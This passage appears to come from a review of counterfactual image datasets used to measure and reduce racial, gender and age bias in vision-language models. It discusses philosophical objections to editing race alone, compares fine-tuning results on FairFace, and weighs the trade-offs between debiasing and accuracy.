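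Chen and colleagues emphasize that the interval for a second multiple-choice measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, excluded zero in all eight cases. The divergence measures how far a group's answers are from everyone's answers combined. An interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of bias here, because the divergence can't be negative and chance differences almost always push it above zero.

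Chen and colleagues used the same measure to compare Gemini's answers on FOCUS and on VisBias, a test with ordinary photographs. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much uncontrolled photographs can matter. On salary, the divergence for Middle Eastern people was 25.8 on VisBias and 2.1 on FOCUS, and for Black people it was 19.4 and 3.9. On education, however, the divergence for both groups was higher on FOCUS. The two tests use different people and scenes, so confounds can't explain the whole difference, but controlling the pictures evidently doesn't always lower the divergence.

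Because of this control, FOCUS covers little. Chen and colleagues tried the multiple-choice questions on two more occupations, software developer and construction labourer, and again found that the results varied by model and occupation. They claim to estimate bias only for faces edited in this way, not for photographs in general.

### Whether anyone can change race alone

Some philosophers and legal scholars think that even a perfect edit would not isolate race or gender. In the best-known statement of this objection, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea of detecting discrimination by changing the race of "otherwise identical units". On this view, race consists partly of social meanings and practices, so a test that removes everything associated with race removes much of race itself.

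In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the 1970s, the university admitted 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. This assumes that an analyst could change one of these without changing the other, a property called *modularity*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex, possibly including the choice of department, are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society, so they can't be separated from sex.

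The usual answer is that a test only needs to change how someone perceives a person's race, not the race itself. This fits image datasets well, because the picture is the model's only input. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that people don't agree on what they are perceiving when they perceive race. They want researchers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and why it makes sense to hold everything else about a person fixed.

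FOCUS instructs the image generator to make the person look like a member of the target group, so what that look is depends on the generator. The definition of gender also shifts within the paper. The main dataset allows changes to hair, but a small trial with androgynous faces forbids changes to hair, makeup or facial hair.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) offers a better defence of such tests. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or White names. The experiment didn't change anyone's race, but the result was informative because employers treat a name as a signal of race. An edited face can signal race in the same way. Researchers can run the test without settling what race is, but they have to argue that the face signals race and not, say, age or wealth. The checks on expression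 and clothing in FOCUS are useful for this reason.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does not assume modularity. It uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which causal laws stay the same and earlier circumstances would have had to be different. A person's clothes or neighbourhood could then change along with their race. This approach seems harder to turn into a set of matched pictures.

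Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides make the same mistake by assuming that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt writes the effect as

effect of race = y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

where y is the response, 1 and 0 stand for two racial groups, and v and v′ are the other features of the two people. If v and v′ follow the same distribution, the result is the all-else-equal effect. If each follows the distribution found in its own group, the result is what Leavitt calls the within-race effect. Both are genuine causal effects, but they answer different questions.

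The choice between the all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect can change the conclusion. Leavitt tested whether Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates by reanalysing an experiment in which voters judged political candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect showed a clear preference.

The same thing could happen with images. Suppose a model recommends $60,000 for any woman in a headscarf and $70,000 for any woman without one, whatever her face looks like. If 40% of the women in one group wear headscarves and none in the other do, the all-else-equal effect is zero, but the model recommends $4,000 less on average for the first group. FOCUS would show no bias, because its edits leave clothes unchanged. An employer whose applicants send in their own photographs would probably care more about the $4,000 difference than about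 the all-else-equal effect.

The philosophical objection is therefore a bigger problem for a finding of no bias than for a finding of bias. A model that changes a salary when only the face changes is concerning under almost any theory of race. But if the salary stays the same, the model may still disadvantage a group based on clothes, hair or surroundings.

Ordinary photographs could capture these effects only if they showed each group as it really is, and web searches often return stereotypes instead. Crossing faces with clothes is more reliable, because Leavitt shows that one randomised experiment can estimate both effects if it pairs every race with every other feature. This makes the dataset larger without adding concepts. Giving each person in FOCUS one alternative outfit would double it from 480 images to 960.

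## Whether training on more concepts reduces bias more

Developers also use counterfactual datasets to reduce bias, by training a model further on the images (fine-tuning). Cheng and colleagues made CMSC for this purpose and argue that a dataset covering many social concepts reduces bias more than a larger one limited to occupations.

### The comparison on FairFace

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned four open chat models on either SocialCounterfactuals or CMSC and tested them on FairFace's photographs of real faces. SocialCounterfactuals provided about 137,000 training images, all depicting occupations, while CMSC provided 48,134 images covering 18 social concepts. The researchers report that LLaVA-7B's bias fell by 30% after training on SocialCounterfactuals and by 64% after training on CMSC.

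The 64% is a reduction in *MinSkew*, the lowest skew of any group, averaged over concepts. MinSkew measures how far the most underrepresented group falls below its fair share. LLaVA-7B scored −2.88 before training on CMSC, so this group typically received about 6% of its fair share. After training, the score was −1.02, or about 36%. MaxSkew fell by only 25%.

| Model | MinSkew before training | After SocialCounterfactuals | After CMSC | MaxSkew before training | After SocialCounterfactuals | After CMSC |
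|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.78 | −1.02 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −1.79 | −1.31 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.63 | −1.82 | −1.39 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The SocialCounterfactuals scores come from Cheng and colleagues' preprint, and the CMSC scores come from the published paper. The scores before training are identical in both, so both papers probably used the same test. The preprint's figures imply a 38% fall for LLaVA-7B, not 30%, which makes the contrast with 64% a little weaker.

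CMSC did better in all eight comparisons, but its advantage varies a lot. For LLaVA-13B, the two MaxSkew scores differ by only 0.002. Cheng and colleagues chose LLaVA-7B as their example, which has one of the two largest gaps in MinSkew.

MinSkew is also noisier than MaxSkew. If a model gives a label to 50 pictures drawn at random from seven equal groups, the lowest skew averages about −0.7 and the highest about 0.4. Training could therefore improve MinSkew just by making a model use its rare labels more often, without changing how it treats any group.

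### What the FairFace question measures

According to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues adapted the list of concepts from SocialCounterfactuals. They asked the same question they had used with CMSC, which tells the model to base its choice on the person's race, gender and age. The model is in effect guessing a person's occupation from a cropped face, and no answer is correct.

A lower score after training could mean that the model's stereotypes are weaker. It could also mean that the model has learned to ignore the instruction about race, gender and age, because the clothes, tools and expressions in the training images were enough to find the answer. Such a model might still use the same stereotypes when it writes a story or recommends a salary.

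A model could get a perfect score by giving everyone the same answer. If it labelled every person in FairFace a chef, each group's share of the chefs would equal its share of the dataset. The fine-tuned models still did well on general tests, so they hadn't broken down completely, but they may have relied on a few labels for this particular question. Counting how often each model used each label would help, as would a second test with neutral wording.

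The occupational labels should, if anything, favour the models trained on SocialCounterfactuals, which makes CMSC's advantage more impressive. But that advantage disappears on the held-out images from SocialCounterfactuals, which do show occupations. On those images, training on SocialCounterfactuals gave the better score in five of the eight comparisons.

### From one kind of concept to another

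Cheng and colleagues also trained models on only one of CMSC's three kinds of concept and tested them on all three. The table shows MaxSkew for two of the models.

| Training images | Qwen-VL, personality | Qwen-VL, responsibility | Qwen-VL, education | LLaVA-7B, personality | LLaVA-7B, responsibility | LLaVA-7B, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 3.98 |
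| Personality | 1.25 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 1.67 | 2.20 | 3.18 |
| Responsibility | 1.90 | 0.12 | 2.39 | 1.74 | 1.44 | 2.77 |
| Education | 1.68 | 0.22 | 2.35 | 1.78 | 1.57 | 2.44 |

All six starting scores are higher than is possible with seven equally represented races, so the sizes of these changes are unreliable. Their directions are probably more informative. Qwen-VL's personality score fell most after training on personality, but training on responsibility or education also lowered it considerably.

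The preprint also reports this experiment for LLaVA-13B and Bunny. In all four models, training on any one kind of concept lowered MaxSkew on the other two kinds, though sometimes only very slightly. Training on the kind being tested lowered it most in nine of 12 cases. One of the three exceptions was LLaVA-13B's personality score, which fell from 0.68 to 0.56 after training on personality, but to 0.34 after training on responsibility.

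A model's stereotypes about different concepts therefore seem partly connected. Training on any one concept may make the model rely less on race, gender and age in general. A developer who trains on one kind of concept can expect some improvement on others, but not necessarily a large one.

Qwen-VL's education score hardly changed under any training, even training on education itself. The problem is therefore not a failure to generalise, and adding more kinds of concept to the dataset would not obviously have solved it.

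SocialCounterfactuals covers only occupations, so training on it provides another test of transfer. It lowered LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew on the CMSC test images from 1.48 to 0.81, the same score as after training on CMSC. But MinSkew barely changed, from −1.62 to −1.60, while training on CMSC raised it to −0.71. The other models also improved much less on MinSkew after training on occupations. Narrow training may therefore reduce the overrepresentation of favoured groups without doing much for underrepresented ones.

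The best available evidence on whether breadth explains the FairFace results comes from training on a single kind of concept. These subsets share CMSC's image generator and race categories, but each has only about 13,000 to 19,000 images, assuming every concept has the same number. On MaxSkew, three of the four models improved less with any single kind than with SocialCounterfactuals, and improved most with the full CMSC. This fits the idea that breadth helps, but the full dataset also has about three times as many images. Qwen-VL scored between 0.65 and 0.70 with the single kinds, about as well as with the full dataset.

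MinSkew gives a different result. Training on the five personality concepts alone brought LLaVA-7B to −1.19, nearly all of the reported 64% improvement. The same training worsened Qwen-VL's MinSkew from −1.63 to −3.16.

### Other explanations for CMSC's advantage

CMSC and SocialCounterfactuals differ in their race and age labels as well as their concepts. CMSC uses the same seven race categories as FairFace, including separate ones for East and Southeast Asian people, whom SocialCounterfactuals combines. Every CMSC image also has an age label, but only about 30,000 SocialCounterfactuals images specify an age, because "young" and "old" are two of that dataset's five physical characteristics. Training on CMSC therefore gives a model more exposure to the groups that the FairFace test compares.

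The image generator may matter too. Cheng and colleagues compared 1,000 images from each dataset with 1,000 real images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how different two collections of images are. CMSC scored 24.35 and SocialCounterfactuals 27.17, so CMSC's images were modestly closer to real photographs. This could help a model trained on CMSC apply what it learned to FairFace.

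Training settings can also have a larger effect than the choice of dataset. In the preprint, raising Bunny's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, improved its FairFace MinSkew from −1.07 to −0.86. Switching between the two datasets changed Bunny's MinSkew by only 0.10. A fair comparison would require tuning the learning rate equally carefully for both datasets.

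Size is the one difference that can't easily explain CMSC's advantage, since CMSC is smaller. More images do seem to help when little else changes. Abdel Magid and colleagues trained CLIP on between 25,000 and 100,000 images of professions, together with a fixed set of about 100,000 other images:

| Images of professions | MaxSkew on FairFace, race | MaxSkew on FairFace, gender |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.41 | 0.26 |
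| 25,000 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 75,000 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Quadrupling the number of profession images reduced the race score by 0.05, less than half the reduction that came with the first 25,000 and the other images. The gender score didn't change until the last step. A larger dataset therefore helps, but with diminishing returns, at least for race.

An experiment to separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of the number and kinds of concepts would use the same image generator, race and age categories, and number of training steps for every dataset. It could compare three occupations, 18 occupations, and 18 concepts of several kinds, each with 12,000 images and with 48,000. Comparing the two sets of occupations would show the effect of more concepts, and comparing the two sets of 18 would show the effect of more kinds. The test should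 use concepts that appear in none of the training sets.

Repeating this three times with different concepts would take 18 training runs per model. Cheng and colleagues needed about 18 GPU-hours for each of their runs, so 18 runs would take roughly 320 GPU-hours. Generating and filtering the images would probably be harder than the training.

### Training CLIP on some occupations and testing it on others

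To test whether training on some occupations reduces bias for others, Howard and colleagues trained CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA on four fifths of the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals and tested them on the rest. CLIP's MaxSkew for race and gender fell from 1.02 to 0.77. Across the three models and the three parts of the dataset, all nine scores fell by 12% to 27%.

The starting score is about what random choice would give, but the fall is still meaningful, because an unbiased model can score well below that level on matched images.

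Some of the "unseen" occupations may not have been entirely new, because the list of occupations included near-duplicates such as "ceo" and "chief executive officer". If Howard and colleagues chose the test occupations at random, the duplicate of a test occupation would be in the training set about 80% of the time. The test images also came from the same generator as the training images and had similar layouts.

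Tests on real photographs avoid the second problem. After CLIP was trained on the race and gender part, its MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA. The VisoGender result is weak evidence because the starting score was already near chance and the test has only 23 occupations. If the score counts the top five results, chance would typically move the average by about 0.03. The PATA result is more relevant to breadth because most of PATA's scenes aren't occupations, but the 12% fall is modest.

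Howard and colleagues infer that the benefits may extend beyond occupations. Their results are some evidence that a dataset with one kind of concept can help with others. But they didn't train on a broader dataset for comparison, so a broader one might have done better.

### Training against the stereotype

Cheng and colleagues also developed a training method to give a model extra examples that contradict its stereotypes. Before each pass through the data, they measure the model's skew for every pairing of attribute and concept, and give each image the most extreme skew among its race, gender and age. If the model associates nurses with women, an image of a female nurse might have a positive skew *s*, and the method keeps it for the next pass with probability 1/(1 + *s*). An image of a male nurse might have a negative skew. The method always keeps such images and occasionally adds extra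 copies of them. It also multiplies each image's training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by e⁻ˢ. Because skew is a logarithm, this factor equals the true share divided by the predicted share, so an image counts double if the model predicts its group at half the true share.

The new method made a large difference for some models. After training on CMSC, Qwen-VL's MaxSkew on FairFace was 0.69 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.26 with the new method. Qwen-VL's education score had been hard to reduce, but the new method lowered it from 2.41 to 0.24 when the training images showed education, and to 0.54 when they showed only personality. The difficulty evidently came from the training method rather than a shortage of concepts.

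| FairFace MaxSkew | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Qwen-VL-7B | Bunny-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals, ordinary | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, counter-stereotype | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| CMSC, ordinary | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| CMSC, counter-stereotype | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

For Qwen-VL, counter-stereotype training on the narrow dataset easily beat ordinary training on the broad one, CMSC. But with counter-stereotype training on both datasets, CMSC gave the lower score for every model, so its advantage doesn't depend on ordinary training.

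The method trains on skew, which is also the test score, so an improvement on a different measure of bias would be more convincing. The two versions of the paper also report the same FairFace MinSkew for LLaVA-7B after counter-stereotype training, −0.8622, although the model was trained on SocialCounterfactuals in one version and on CMSC in the other. A match to four decimal places is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

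### The cost to accuracy

Training a model to be less biased can make it worse at other tasks. Howard and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, fell from 59.3% to 55.4% after such training. CLIP became slightly better at finding the right caption for an image (its first result was correct 69.2% of the time, up from 67.1%) and slightly worse at finding the right image for a caption.

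Abdel Magid and colleagues reduced bias more, but their model lost more accuracy. For one version of CLIP, MaxSkew for race on FairFace fell from 0.41 to 0.25, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. These figures are for a model that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned CLIP. Developers can choose a different mixture, and both fairness and ImageNet accuracy improved when the fine-tuned weights made up no more than about 20% of it.

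Cheng and colleagues report almost no loss in general performance. LLaVA-7B's score on MMBench, a general test for chat models, fell from 64.7 to 63.9 with ordinary fine-tuning on CMSC and to 64.2 with the counter-stereotype method. Low learning rates help explain why the drop was so small. The higher rate that improved Bunny's MinSkew in the preprint also cut its accuracy at reading text in images from 65% to 41%. A dataset's apparent effect on bias therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to lose, and comparisons between datasets should hold that loss equal.

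### Reducing bias without pictures of each concept

A developer can also put the training concepts in the questions, as testers do. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* trained five chat models on half of its traits, skills and occupations and tested them on the other half. The photographs don't show the answers, so the training pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 50% each.

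| Average of five models | Traits with significant bias | Skills | Occupations | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86% | 48% | 56% | 60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | 45 |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | 54 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It reduced bias less but preserved more accuracy. The training generalised to new concepts in all three categories, and adding a concept required no new images. But LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was the least biased of the five models before training, became more biased. The fall in MMBench scores may come partly from the 50% target, because a model could meet it by becoming undecided about multiple-choice questions in general.

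Some newer methods don't train on concepts. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 labelled photographs per group to find how a model represents race and gender internally. When an image shows a person, the method shifts the model's representation of the image towards the other groups and combines the resulting predictions for each word of the answer.

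This method cut a measure of racial bias in Qwen3-VL by 55% for occupations, 52% for descriptions such as "terrorist" and 53% for personality traits. The reductions are similar even though the method had no examples of any of these concepts. This suggests that a developer may be able to reduce many stereotypes at once by changing how the model uses race, without a broad training dataset. However, Xiao and colleagues chose the strength of the shift separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the test data, so a single setting might work less evenly. Qwen3-VL's MMBench score also fell from 83.9 to 81.7. They didn't compare the method with fine-tuning on counterfactual images, so their results don't show which works better.

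Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the loss of accuracy from debiasing in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. They calculate the correction with a formula that limits how much usefulness the model can lose, and they say most earlier methods lack this guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues trained models that are now several generations old. Repeating their FairFace test on current models would probably require a different question, because newer models often refuse to judge people from photographs. If a model always refuses, its answers have no skew for training to reduce.
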